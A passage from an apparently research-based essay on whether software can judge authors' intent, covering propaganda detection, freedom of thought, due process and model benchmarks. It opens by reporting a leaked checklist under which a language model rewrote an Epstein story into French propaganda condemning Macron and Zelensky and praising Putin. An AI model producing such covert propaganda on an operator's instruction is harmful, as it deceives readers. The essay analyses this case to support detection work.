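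One article began with the full list of ten instructions given to the model, along with the model's notes on how it had carried out each. The model had to extract an article and rewrite it in French, changing the wording but keeping the substance and the people. It was not to mention other media or anyone not in the original. It also had to condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and speak well of Putin. The source article was about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. The model noted that it had added the condemnations and praised Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision".

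Icard and colleagues then looked for the effects of these instructions across the whole collection.

| Instruction | What the team measured | Journalists' articles | Campaign's articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract an article and reword it | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |
| Mention no other media | Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
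| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Dwell on France's economic problems | Negative tone | Lower and stable | Higher, and rising towards the end |

The team did not test whether the articles as a whole favoured Putin, which would have been the most direct check.

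The match is evidence that the checklist, or something like it, shaped more than one article. It is weaker evidence that such measurements could expose an undiscovered campaign. The two collections differ in several ways, including human versus machine authorship, so propagandist intent alone may not explain the gaps. Ordinary opinion writing also shares some traits with propaganda. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which annotators classed 78% of propagandist articles as opinion, but also 55% of mainstream ones. The leak counts are approximate because nobody checked the model that searched for leaks against human judgments.

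Icard and colleagues observe that studies of persuasion "infer intent from text" without access to what the operator asked for, but the checklist contains the request itself. It is external evidence in Wimsatt and Beardsley's sense, like a poet's journal, and is close to a real-world case of assigned intent. Anyone who reads it can see that the attack on Zelensky did not grow out of the Epstein story. It doesn't show why the operators wanted Putin praised, but a moderator doesn't need to know that. Operators who proofread leave no checklist, however, and Icard and colleagues note that the absence of leaks doesn't show that a human wrote the text.

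### Whether a flag can stay neutral

Technique detection and rhetoric highlighting both use words that presume a motive. Forethought, for example, calls its categories "potentially manipulative moves", and people don't usually call an honest mistake manipulative. One way to sort the flags is to ask whether each could apply to an author who acted in good faith.

| Flag | What a tool can show the reader | Could it be true of an honest author? |
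| --- | --- | --- |
| No source for a claim | The claim and what a search turned up | Yes |
| Misrepresented citation | The claim beside the cited passage | Yes, if the author misread it |
| Selective quoting | The quotation and the omitted lines | Yes, though "selective" suggests a purpose |
| Loaded language | The word | Yes, since the author may be frightened or angry |
| Insinuation | The words and the tool's guess at the hint | Hardly, because hinting is something people do on purpose |
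| Smear | The accusation and its target | Hardly, because the word implies an aim to damage |

Smears are the most common technique in the Indian collection, at about 22% of the marked passages, and the label is also one of those that imply the most about the author. A designer could replace "insinuation" with a description, such as "this sentence suggests a cover-up and offers no evidence of one". That would keep the useful part of the flag and drop the accusation. *BAIT* instead labels what a passage does to a reader, which avoids claims about the author but makes a claim about readers that also needs evidence.

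Even a carefully worded flag can lead readers to infer a motive. As Wimsatt and Beardsley recognised, people understand practical messages partly by working out what the sender intends, so they are likely to treat a flag as a clue. Some philosophers hold that a work means whatever a suitable audience would best guess its author intended, given the public information. A flag adds to that information. Experiments are needed to establish how readers react to labels, but a designer can't assume that no reader will take "no source given" to mean "liar".

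Reliability scores encourage readers even more strongly to infer intent. If a company's false statements nearly all favour its own share price, readers will suspect deceit, and they may be right. Defenders of the approach can answer that readers draw this conclusion themselves and can check the statements, whereas an intent label gives them the conclusion. This is an advantage when readers look at the evidence, but a smaller one when they see only a warning beside a name. An operator who can predict the inference also shares some responsibility for it.

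Avoiding the word "intent" does not prevent misuse either. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use propaganda detectors to suppress satire, legitimate criticism or political expression, and they recommend using the systems only to support trained human reviewers. Afroz and colleagues add that nobody should use the output to decide whether a political opinion is legitimate.

The restraint also has a drawback with mal-information. If the vaccine trial really had stopped for a routine reason, the operative could cite an impeccable source and choose the moment and audience that would cause the most alarm. A citation check would find nothing wrong. The only thing left to flag would be the hint in "nobody will say why", and a careful operative would leave that out.

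## The case against motive verdicts by governments and platforms

To stop an operative that careful, a platform or government has to judge motive. Many civil-liberties advocates think neither should use software to do this, usually because they say the software gets motives wrong. Some go further and say that a body which can close an account, refuse a visa or make an arrest shouldn't have software for judging motives even if it is accurate. No single organisation makes the whole case, and its parts come from a United Nations expert, an American digital-rights group and a Supreme Court ruling about property tax.

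### Freedom of thought

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may restrict expression to protect, for example, public safety, health or the rights of others, but they may not interfere with thought at all, even in an emergency. Shaheed's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (2021) was the first comprehensive attempt within the UN to spell out what that absolute protection covers.

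Two of the elements that Shaheed identifies bear on intent labels. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts or punish them for their thoughts, which include beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions they haven't carried out. A punishment may violate the right "regardless of whether those thoughts were accurately identified or not". On this view, an official who punishes a student for inferred extremist sympathies commits the same wrong whether or not the inference is correct.

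Shaheed cites reports that Chinese authorities use "emotion detection" technology to infer criminal states of mind among the public, which could lead to sanctions. Some states have tried to make it a crime to view online material that might help a terrorist. In both cases the authorities act on a guess about what someone is thinking, before that person has done anything comparably harmful.

The argument is harder to apply to a published post. The operative has already acted on the intention by posting, and a post is expression, which states may limit. Criminal courts also consider the state of mind behind an act, as the Supreme Court did in Counterman's case. The argument therefore has most force when the words are lawful and the penalty depends only on the inferred motive. If a government lets the parent post the false sentence about the vaccine trial but fines the operative for the identical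 sentence, the reason for the fine matters. A fine for concealing who paid for the post punishes conduct and doesn't require anyone to infer a motive, while a fine for wanting fewer people vaccinated comes close to punishing a thought.

Shaheed acknowledges that the law on freedom of thought is undeveloped. No treaty defines "thought", and one scholar called the right "the only human right without any real application". Some experts would extend the right to diaries and search histories. Others would include the expression of thoughts, but Shaheed cautions that this could stretch an absolute right too far. It is also uncertain how far the right applies to platforms. Shaheed suggests that private bodies can violate it and asks technology companies to check whether their products do, but the Covenant's legal duties fall on states.

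### What the tools could not do in 2017

Duarte and colleagues wrote *Mixed Messages?* for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, which published it in November 2017. Policymakers were then proposing to mine social media for policing and immigration decisions. The paper describes five limits of the text classifiers of the time:

- They worked best on the kind of text that developers had trained them on.
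- They were likely to be less accurate for minority groups whose language was scarce in the training data.
- They needed precise definitions, which policy debates rarely supplied.
- Their accuracy was too doubtful for decisions with serious consequences, and so was the agreement among the people who labelled the examples.
- People could easily evade them.

A plan by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to screen immigrants and visa applicants showed the problem of definitions. ICE wanted software that would estimate a person's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and assess whether the person intended to commit a crime. In a letter to members of a congressional committee, CDT (2018) objected that there was no objective or legal definition of a positive contribution on which to train an algorithm. ICE dropped the machine-learning part in spring 2018,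 citing cost and logistics, but did not concede CDT's objection.

A month before the paper appeared, a machine translation error led police to arrest a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank. He had posted a photograph of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, holding a coffee and a cigarette, with an Arabic greeting. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that police knew attackers had used bulldozers before. They considered the translation and the picture together and arrested him on suspicion of incitement, though no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Police discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go. A Facebook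 engineering manager told Gizmodo that the company's translation system had made an error.

Nobody established the cause publicly. Commenters on Language Log suggested that the man had used a colloquial verb rare in the software's training text, and that the software might have confused it with a similar word.

However, the software only translated a word, and officers attributed a motive to the man. The case is therefore weak evidence about intent classifiers but better evidence about how people use a machine's output when they already suspect someone and can't check the original.

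It also raises doubts about human review of whatever the software flags, the remedy that Duarte and colleagues considered essential. A recent Oversight Board case shows the same weakness. An Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem across eight images, calling on readers to protest. One image contained two slurs. Meta's software flagged that image, and a moderator who couldn't see the other seven removed it and put a strike on the account. A second reviewer upheld the decision. Meta restored the image only when the board took up the case, and the board found that exceptions to the slur rule covered it.

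Language models have since removed some of the limits that Duarte and colleagues described. They work in many languages, and an operator can give them a written rule instead of training a new classifier for each kind of text. A current model would very probably recognise the greeting, particularly if it could see the photograph. CDT's letter also cited a study in which language-identification tools mistook tweets in African-American English for a foreign language, and one tool labelled them Danish with near-total confidence. Current models are unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but a system can identify the language correctly and still misread the speaker, as Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs showed.

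A model needs definitions however well it reads. It can't predict who will contribute positively to society until somebody decides what that means, though it may well return a score.

### Disproving a state of mind

Due process requires a government to follow a fair procedure before it takes something from a person. Civil libertarians object that no procedure is fair if the accused has to disprove a motive. The parent may still have the clinic's notice about the holiday closure, which would explain the mistake. But most honest beliefs leave no such record, and the parent's sincere denial would read much like the operative's false one.

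The best legal authority for this objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). In 1954 California added an oath to the form veterans used to claim a property-tax exemption. Claimants had to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by unlawful means or supporting a foreign government in a war against the United States. Two veterans of the Second World War crossed out the oath, and the assessors refused them the exemption.

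The Court assumed, without deciding, that California could withhold the exemption from people whose advocacy was criminal. But it rejected the state's method, which required claimants to prove, before the assessor and again in court, that they were not such people. Justice William Brennan wrote that the procedures for establishing the facts have "an importance fully as great as the validity of the substantive rule". Where speech was at stake, the state had to bear the burden of proof. Officials had argued that refusing a tax exemption couldn't infringe free speech because the exemption was a privilege. Brennan replied that refusing it because of someone's speech had the same deterrent effect as a fine. His reply is relevant to intent labels because an operator can also call a visa or an account a privilege.

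*Speiser* concerned what the veterans advocated, not why, so it supports the argument about motives only by analogy. The analogy is strong, since it is even harder to prove what one was thinking than what one has or hasn't advocated. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1961), however, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Speiser* and let California refuse a law licence to an applicant who wouldn't answer questions about Communist Party membership. Neither the First Amendment nor the guarantee of due process binds private platforms.

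Platforms have often expected authors to make their intent clear. In 2015 Facebook expected users to state their purpose clearly when they shared hate speech to raise awareness of it, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023). It also asked people to attach their names and profiles to satire about hate speech. Meta has since deleted a sentence that required people to "clearly indicate their intent", but still reserves the right to remove a post when the intention is unclear. Visa applicants are worse off because they often receive no reasons, can't see the evidence and have no appeal, as CDT (2018) told the State Department.

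### Replies

Defenders of intent labels answer that people judge intent every day. Editors reject articles they think are disguised advertising. Moderators have to decide what a user meant by an ambiguous phrase, a difficulty that Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) discusses. Courts judge intent when a person's liberty is at stake.

This shows that judging motive isn't wrong in itself, but the courts' record is only partly reassuring. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders under a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. The lead opinion held that prosecutors had to prove an intent to overthrow the government by force, but reasoned that people who organise to advocate overthrow certainly "intend to bring about that overthrow". Proof of intent is a weak safeguard if a court can infer the intent from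 the advocacy itself. A classifier that infers malice from a storyline, as those trained on MALINT do, makes a similar inference.

Defenders can also argue that a written system is fairer than hidden human judgment, because an auditor can run a classifier on the same post under a hundred different names, count the errors and publish them. Nobody can do that to a consular officer, or to the two people who reviewed the Argentine poem. This is a good argument for a system that outsiders can test, but governments have not always built such systems. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found in 2017 that the department's pilots for screening social media lacked clear criteria for success, so an auditor would have had nothing to test them against. An officer's prejudice is also easier to recognise as one person's opinion than prejudice built into software. In a letter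 about ICE's plan, a coalition of civil-rights groups feared that the software would hide politicised and discriminatory decisions behind "a veneer of objectivity" (Human Rights Watch, 2017).

Civil libertarians have most trouble answering the argument that ignoring intent also harms people. A platform that ignores intent removes protest poems and rebuttals of hate speech along with the hate speech itself. It also lets operatives continue, which harms readers who put off a vaccination because of what they read.

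A possible compromise is to let an inferred motive excuse an author but never condemn one. A moderator could restore the Argentine poem because its purpose was protest, but could not remove an otherwise permissible post because its author seemed malicious. This works for slurs, where the words alone would break the rule and the purpose justifies an exception. It fails for disinformation, because a rule against deliberate deception cannot be enforced without looking for bad intent. An operator that adopted the compromise would have to write rules about falsity, hidden payment or fake accounts instead, and would miss some deceivers who broke none of them.

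### If the classifier were perfect

If a classifier always identified an author's motive correctly, most of the objections in *Mixed Messages?* would no longer apply, since they concern errors. The demand for clear definitions would remain, because a classifier can only be right about categories that somebody has defined, and an operator could define "malicious" to include criticism of itself.

If the classifier made no mistakes, the due-process argument would be weaker, because a burden of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. But an accused author couldn't know that the classifier was perfect, and the operator couldn't demonstrate it, because the only direct evidence of a motive is the author's own account, which deceivers falsify. The author would still need to hear the reasons and be able to challenge them, and could also dispute whether the penalty was proportionate.

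Of the three arguments, only the one from freedom of thought would become stronger if classifiers were perfect, because people would then have no private motives. Shaheed considers clear protections urgent because technology may one day infer thoughts accurately. But this argument has the least settled law behind it and covers the fewest cases. It would protect the student whose lawful posts led an official to infer a forbidden sympathy, but would give little help to the operative, who has acted on the intention by publishing.

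## Can intent be read from text?

A classifier that receives only the text cannot identify every author's intent, because people with different intents can write the same words. The parent, the satirist and the operative posted the same sentence about the vaccine trial, so the classifier gets the same input for all three. Whether it returns the same label each time or picks one at random, it cannot reliably be right about all of them. A human reader who sees only the sentence has the same limitation.

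### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 100 accounts post the same false sentence. Seventy belong to people who believe it, 20 to operatives and 10 to satirists. A system that reads only the sentence is most accurate if it labels every copy an honest mistake, which is right 70% of the time. If it instead assigned labels at random in those proportions, it would be right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time.

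Let *p* be the share of authors who have a given intent and *q* the probability that the system returns that label. Expected accuracy is the sum of *p* × *q* over all intents. Since the values of *q* add up to 1, the sum can't exceed the largest *p*, which is 0.70 here. A better model may get closer to that limit, but it can exceed it only with more information.

The most useful thing an automated labelling system could report is the share of people posting a sentence who have each intent, for example that one in five mean to mislead. That figure describes the sentence but doesn't identify which of those people mean to mislead.

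Real posts usually differ in wording, and the ceiling rises when people with different intents write differently. A stronger model helps in those cases because it can detect smaller differences. It can't help when people repost or when an operative copies the parent's sentence, because the words are identical.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) raises the broader question of what any system could infer about speakers' intended meanings from the forms of language alone, however much text it observed. Researchers have studied this less than the conventional meanings of words and sentences. The argument from identical posts is narrower and needs less theory, because it applies even to a reader who knows the language perfectly.

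Intent is also hard to read from charts. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026), a study of misleading charts, points out that a truncated axis, which starts above zero and so exaggerates differences, can be deliberate or accidental.

### What context adds

Sometimes a message doesn't reveal its author's intent, but the sentence before it does. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. The final message is identical in both versions, but in one the sender has just said they are proud of the work and want recognition, and in the other they have asked for blunt criticism. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal state, at a point inside the identical message, so it could separate the two intents only if the model had carried the difference forward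 from the earlier clause. To keep the probe from relying on particular words, they wrote each intent in eight ways and tested the probe on wordings it hadn't seen.

Research has found that models represent the sender's intent more reliably than they act on it, so a model can use context when it has some. But the senders in this research more or less state their intent, which an operative won't do.

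An author's past posts are another source of context. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) tested how much they help models detect sarcasm. It used two collections of tweets. The larger had 27,177 tweets, labelled by their authors' own hashtags, such as #sarcasm, which the researchers then deleted. The smaller had 701 tweets, labelled by outside readers. Some models were given only the author's earlier tweets, without the tweet they had to classify. The table shows the best F1 for each type of model.

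| What the model saw | Label from the author's hashtag | Label from outside readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| The author's earlier tweets only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.739 |

Authors' histories predicted the labels they gave their tweets better than the tweets themselves did, and adding the tweets raised scores by only about 0.01. The histories were poor predictors of what readers would think. When the researchers relabelled the smaller collection by hashtag, the history-only models' scores rose from 0.46–0.55 to 0.77–0.83. These models are long out of date, but the comparison between kinds of evidence is still useful.

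A model that never reads the post can't determine why somebody wrote it, because it has only learned what kind of person usually jokes. Such a model would usually label a satirist's posts correctly but would mislabel a sincere warning from the same person. With a label like "meant to mislead", the same method would accuse people of deception because of their past behaviour. An operator could not detect this problem from an F1 of 0.92, because on average people do behave as they did before.

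Giving a model facts about the event intrudes less on privacy than giving it facts about the author. Wu and colleagues had a language model write misleading versions of verified news items, then gave GPT-4o each picture and caption with and without a trustworthy article on the same event, using no private information. The article raised the share of subtly distorted captions that GPT-4o recognised from 21.8% to 70.2%, and of heavily distorted captions from 51.6% to 93.3%. However, an article can show only that a caption departs from the facts, so it can't distinguish the parent's post from the operative's, since both depart from the facts equally far.

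### The price of private context

The evidence that would distinguish the parent from the operative is mostly private. If a friend had messaged the parent an hour before the post to say that the trial was still running, that message would come close to proving that the parent knew. An invoice to the operative's client would be similarly strong evidence of the operative's intent. A system would have to read people's correspondence to get this evidence.

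*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can infer people's mental states, rather than their intent, from their messages. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts donated their private Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all, and filled in eight questionnaires about the previous month. Ten open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6, read the messages from that month and predicted the answers.

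The models did best on experiences that leave a visible event in the messages, but even there their agreement with participants' own reports was modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, concordance was 0.35 for discussing mental health online, 0.27 for discrimination and 0.20 for hostile treatment by peers. For the other five questionnaires, on topics such as feeling supported, belonging and comparing oneself with others, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.05.

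Some failures looked like successes because the models tended to guess within a narrow range, which keeps errors small but hides the differences between people. On belonging, the predicted scores were on average about 75% of the way to a perfect match, but they fell in the right quarter of the scale only 24% to 32% of the time.

The models also treated kind messages as proof that the recipient felt supported, but participants' own answers often differed. Giving the models better-targeted excerpts improved most predictions but made predictions about support slightly worse. Ding and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant evidence is a separate problem from having evidence that can support the inference.

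The study suggests that models identify events better than feelings, and much of the evidence about intent consists of events, such as a payment, a warning from a friend or the same sentence posted from 40 accounts. But judging whether someone believed the warning is closer to the questionnaire tasks on which the models failed.

Most of the privacy risk fell on people who had never joined the study, because participants wrote only 31.6% of the messages and nearly 8,000 conversation partners wrote the rest. Ding and colleagues obtained consent from participants, and from the parents of those under 18. Participants then downloaded and donated their archives. Software replaced names and places before analysis, the researchers never read the messages, and the models ran inside a secure system so that no text went to an outside company. Ding and colleagues still think removing names reduces the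 risk but does not guarantee anonymity. A platform or government that screens posts for bad intent could hardly ask the consent of everyone who has ever written to each author.

### Charts judged by experts

Of the direct tests of intent, Blasilli and Angelini's *True (VIS) Lies* uses the newest models. It tested 16 models that can read images, including GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version) and Kimi-K2.5, on 2,336 tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic, each containing a chart. Earlier researchers had judged half of the charts misleading and recorded what was wrong with each of those.

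Blasilli and Angelini's labelling scheme has nine intents and, unlike MALINT's, includes accidental ones. Five of the nine are deliberate, such as selective reporting or shaping a chart to support a claim. The four accidental ones are putting looks before accuracy, not knowing how to make a good chart, lacking space, and forgetting relevant context. A model could choose several intents, rated each from 0 to 6, and could answer that it was unsure.

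The models did badly at their first task, deciding whether a chart was misleading. Blasilli and Angelini scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, and GPT-5.4 scored highest. It flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading, compared with 50% of all charts in the collection. Gemma 3 flagged almost every chart. The models' explanations varied mainly with the chart's subject and were much alike whether or not the chart was misleading.

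Small models in the study by Wu and colleagues did the opposite and trusted nearly everything. A model's default verdict evidently depends a good deal on the model, the task and the prompt. An operator may mistake that default for a finding about the author.

To study intent separately from detection, Blasilli and Angelini then told the models and 11 visualisation experts that the charts were misleading and listed the errors. The experts tended to blame poor chart-making skills for design errors, such as an unsuitable way of drawing the data, and deliberate manipulation for errors of reasoning, such as cherry-picking. Lack of skill made up 13% to 28% of their attributions for design errors and 2% to 14% for errors of reasoning.

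No model reproduced the experts' whole pattern of attributions. GPT-5.4 got the direction right on lack of skill but failed on selective reporting, which the experts linked strongly to cherry-picking. When the errors were listed, the models became more similar to one another but still differed from the experts. Individual models' similarity to the experts ranged from 0.44 to 0.73, where 1 means the same profile of attributions.

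These results suggest that agreement among several models may reflect only tendencies the models share, even if an operator treats it as confirmation of a verdict.

In a second collection of 130 misleading charts, the models also gave higher ratings to intent when the prompt described the chart as misleading. Among the larger models, the rise was greatest for deliberate intents. A moderation system that passes a flagged post to a second model and mentions the flag in the prompt could therefore lead that model to attribute malice when the first had not.

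The experts' judgments are a reasonable standard for what a chart conveys to a trained reader, but a weaker one for what its author meant. Each expert judged only 12 charts, and on average they rated their own expertise in misleading charts at 4.45 out of 7. Nobody asked the people who posted the charts what they intended, so when GPT-5.4 and the experts disagree about a truncated axis, either or both could be wrong about the author's intent. The study also used only one prompt per condition, so different wording might change how the models rank. Its detection scores are stronger evidence than its intent scores, because an expert can check whether a chart misleads by examining the chart.

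### Labels from the authors themselves

Asking the author avoids that difficulty. The most encouraging result comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026). Fifty-five people wrote 335 short texts, each answering a question the writer had chosen. For each text, the writer also invented two decoy questions that it might plausibly have answered. They wrote by hand in a classroom so that they could not use a language model and the texts could not already be in a model's training data. One text answered "Why do people get upset?", and one of its decoys was why it is hard to stay calm when things go wrong.

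Given a text and three candidate questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the original question with an F1 of 0.76. Human readers scored 0.60, and a simple word-based model scored 0.35, close to chance. When asked to write the question instead of choosing it, Gemini 2.5 Pro again came closer to the original than people did. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The purpose could be identified because it had shaped the text. Authors who answered a "why" question used more causal expressions than authors who answered other kinds, and those who explained a procedure used words like "first" and "then". The authors also had no reason to hide anything. But the question a text answers is only its most immediate purpose. All 335 texts were written because researchers had asked for them, and no model could have inferred this from the words.

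Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. One of the earlier Gemini models always reported more than 80% confidence in its guesses, and the correlation between its confidence and how close it came was only 0.25. An operator couldn't rely on such confidence scores to decide when to abstain.

Li and colleagues compared emotion labels for 729 social media posts in a harder test. Each post's author had chosen from 27 emotions or "neutral". Some readers of each post shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three others differed from the author on at least two of these. The table compares the scores of both groups of readers with those of the language models.

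| Who labelled the post | F1 against the author's own labels |
| --- | --- |
| Language models | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.28 |

The figures are macro averages, which count every emotion equally, however rare. Models did better than people overall, though similar readers matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models also agreed with one another more consistently than the human readers did, but here too agreement did not show that they had read the author correctly. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made a statistically detectable difference, but it was too small to matter in practice.

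Outsiders had little trouble with posts that named the emotion, recognising joy from "happy" and gratitude from "thank you". They did badly on posts with few emotional words. For example, one author introduced a pet dove and marked the post with love, excitement and optimism. Outsiders also did badly on replies taken from Reddit threads without the surrounding conversation. Some authors marked a post as neutral although its words were plainly emotional.

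Li and colleagues expect the same difficulty wherever software infers an author's private state. The emotion scores don't transfer to intent, though. They come from a list of 28 overlapping categories, in which joy and excitement are separate answers. Such a list lowers everyone's score, and most intent schemes are much shorter. People often show an emotion without trying to, but they usually want readers to understand what a message is for. That makes an ordinary intent easier to read than an emotion, as the results from Creanga and Dinu suggest. An intent to deceive works only if readers don't see it, so it should be harder to read than either.

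The pattern of failure does carry over. Outsiders succeed when the author has stated the answer, but they guess when it lies in the author's circumstances. A label such as "undermining public institutions" may describe a reader's impression of the text when the author was simply angry about a hospital bill.

Self-reports can also be unreliable. Authors in the study labelled their own posts, which were up to a year old, and Li and colleagues suspected that some of these labels were careless. They kept those labels because nobody else could check them.

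*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) found a similar gap with two labels instead of 28. Three outside readers labelled each tweet. All the readers were of the same gender and from the same country, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa between 0.36 and 0.39. By majority vote, they missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). Of the 111 tweets they labelled sarcastic, the writers had meant 50 (45%) sincerely.

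In one of the sarcastic tweets, the author thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The author explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience, which a reader who wasn't there has little reason to suspect.

The software of the time did much worse than the readers. The best model reached an F1 of 0.364 on the authors' labels, although the same design had scored 0.874 on an older collection that used hashtags as labels. The model and its score are now out of date, but the human result is less likely to become outdated because it shows how much of an intended meaning fails to reach strangers who share the author's language. The gap between the model's two scores also shows how a system can look excellent when the test is built from texts chosen because their intent is explicit.

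### Intent assigned in advance

Deceivers won't report their intent truthfully, so the only way to be sure of a deceptive intent is to create it. Wu and colleagues did this in DeceptionDecoded, a collection of 12,000 news items that GPT-4o generated by following briefs and using verified originals. The originals covered ten subjects, including politics, disasters and health, and the researchers left out any that named an individual. Each brief targeted up to three of eight areas of society. Each original received three new captions and three new pictures, and each set of three contained a faithful version, a subtle distortion and a significant distortion.

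One original caption described people laying flowers near the place where flight MH17 crashed in Ukraine. In the subtly distorted version, they were "seemingly indifferent" to the crash site, and in the significantly distorted version, they were celebrating near the wreckage.

Wu and colleagues gave 14 models each item together with the trustworthy article and asked whether the item's creator had intentionally distorted the news. The table shows the percentage of items that each of six models classified correctly when prompted to look for inconsistencies.

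| Model | Captions: subtle | Captions: significant | Captions: faithful | Images: subtle | Images: significant | Images: faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| o4-mini | 72.4 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 46.3 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 50.3 | 71.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 93.3 | 86.6 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
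| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5 | 94.6 | 78.0 | 56.9 | 74.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.8 | 45.9 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

The larger models recognised more than 90% of the gross distortions in captions but missed between a fifth and a third of the subtle ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught the largest share of subtle distortions, partly because it flagged captions more readily, and it wrongly flagged 22% of the faithful ones. GPT-4o mini rarely flagged a faithful item but missed most of the distorted ones. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models can do at least this well.

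Images were harder. No model in the collection's main test recognised more than 57% of the subtle distortions in pictures, and the larger models wrongly flagged more of the faithful pictures as distorted. This was partly because the image generator sometimes drew the detail that revealed the distortion unclearly. On a sample of 200 items with pictures from a better generator, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 66% on subtle distortions and from 69% to 84% on significant ones. When the researchers used software to edit the original photograph instead of drawing a new one, accuracy fell to 48% and 61%.

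People found the subtle cases difficult too. Three graduate students checked 240 items and disagreed on 36, of which 32 were subtle distortions. One caption described a "dangerous wolf pack" near popular hiking trails in Yellowstone, while the original mentioned only a wolf pack in the snow. The caption could be read as inventing a threat, or as inferring some danger from the presence of wolves in a park full of hikers. GPT-4o had been told to mislead, so there was a correct answer, but the wording didn't make that intent clear enough for all three students to agree.

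The researchers also asked the models which areas of society the creator wanted to influence, which was their closest question to why the creator made the item. The best F1 was 0.69 for subtle captions and 0.47 for subtle images. "Psychological and emotional manipulation" was among the creator's aims in 87% of the subtle captions, and "public health and safety" in 46%. With all the labels pooled, a program that always gave those two answers would score about 0.60 on the subtle captions and 0.65 on the subtle images. The comparison is slightly unfair because the models first had to notice that an item was misleading, but the results still give little evidence that they could tell one aim from another.

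A more basic problem is that the collection contains no honest mistakes. Every item that departs from the article does so because GPT-4o was told to mislead. A model that called every inconsistency deliberate would therefore get a perfect score, but it would also call the parent's mistake deliberate. This may be why a second prompt, which told the models to consider what the item implied, did no better on captions than the search for inconsistencies and did worse on images, even though implication should matter more for judging intent. The MALINT collection of Modzelewski and colleagues also lacks honest mistakes.

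DeceptionDecoded is therefore good evidence that models can notice when a caption departs from a known account, and that they do this less well when the departure is slight or is in the picture. A benchmark that tested whether models can read intent would need honest errors that are as wrong as the deliberate ones, such as captions by people who had misread the article. If an honest and a dishonest author wrote the same caption, a model could tell them apart only if the benchmark also included information about the authors.

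## Whose motives are misjudged, and how bias becomes entrenched

Information about an author can also mislead a model. If a prompt mentions that an author resents a colleague or comes from China, the model may change its label even if that fact played no part in the writing. Without such information, a model must still assume something about why people act, and its assumptions may be kinder or harsher than a human reader's.

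### A charitable default

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, measured that presumption with a story about a whistleblower. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. In one version Dr Bauer tells nobody, and in the other three Dr Bauer tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The models rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with three statements each on duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm someone.

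Wu and Shi tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, and four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They compared the models' ratings with those of two groups from earlier research, one of 125 people and one of 742. Each model answered as 200 simulated respondents per version, with ages and genders matched to the human groups.

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all five models rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and the wish to harm lower. Gemma's ratings were about one point higher than people's for concern for others and about one point lower for self-interest. Gemma's ratings for the wish to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people's in every version, and the Claude models' were 0.08 to 1.71 points lower whenever Dr Bauer reported.

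A rating scale suggests malice to the model, so Wu and Shi tested whether a model would mention it unprompted. They used a parallel story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the earlier research, 201 people had explained in their own words why he acted that way. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Another language model then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

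| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, with an irrelevant sentence added | Gemma, with a grudge added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
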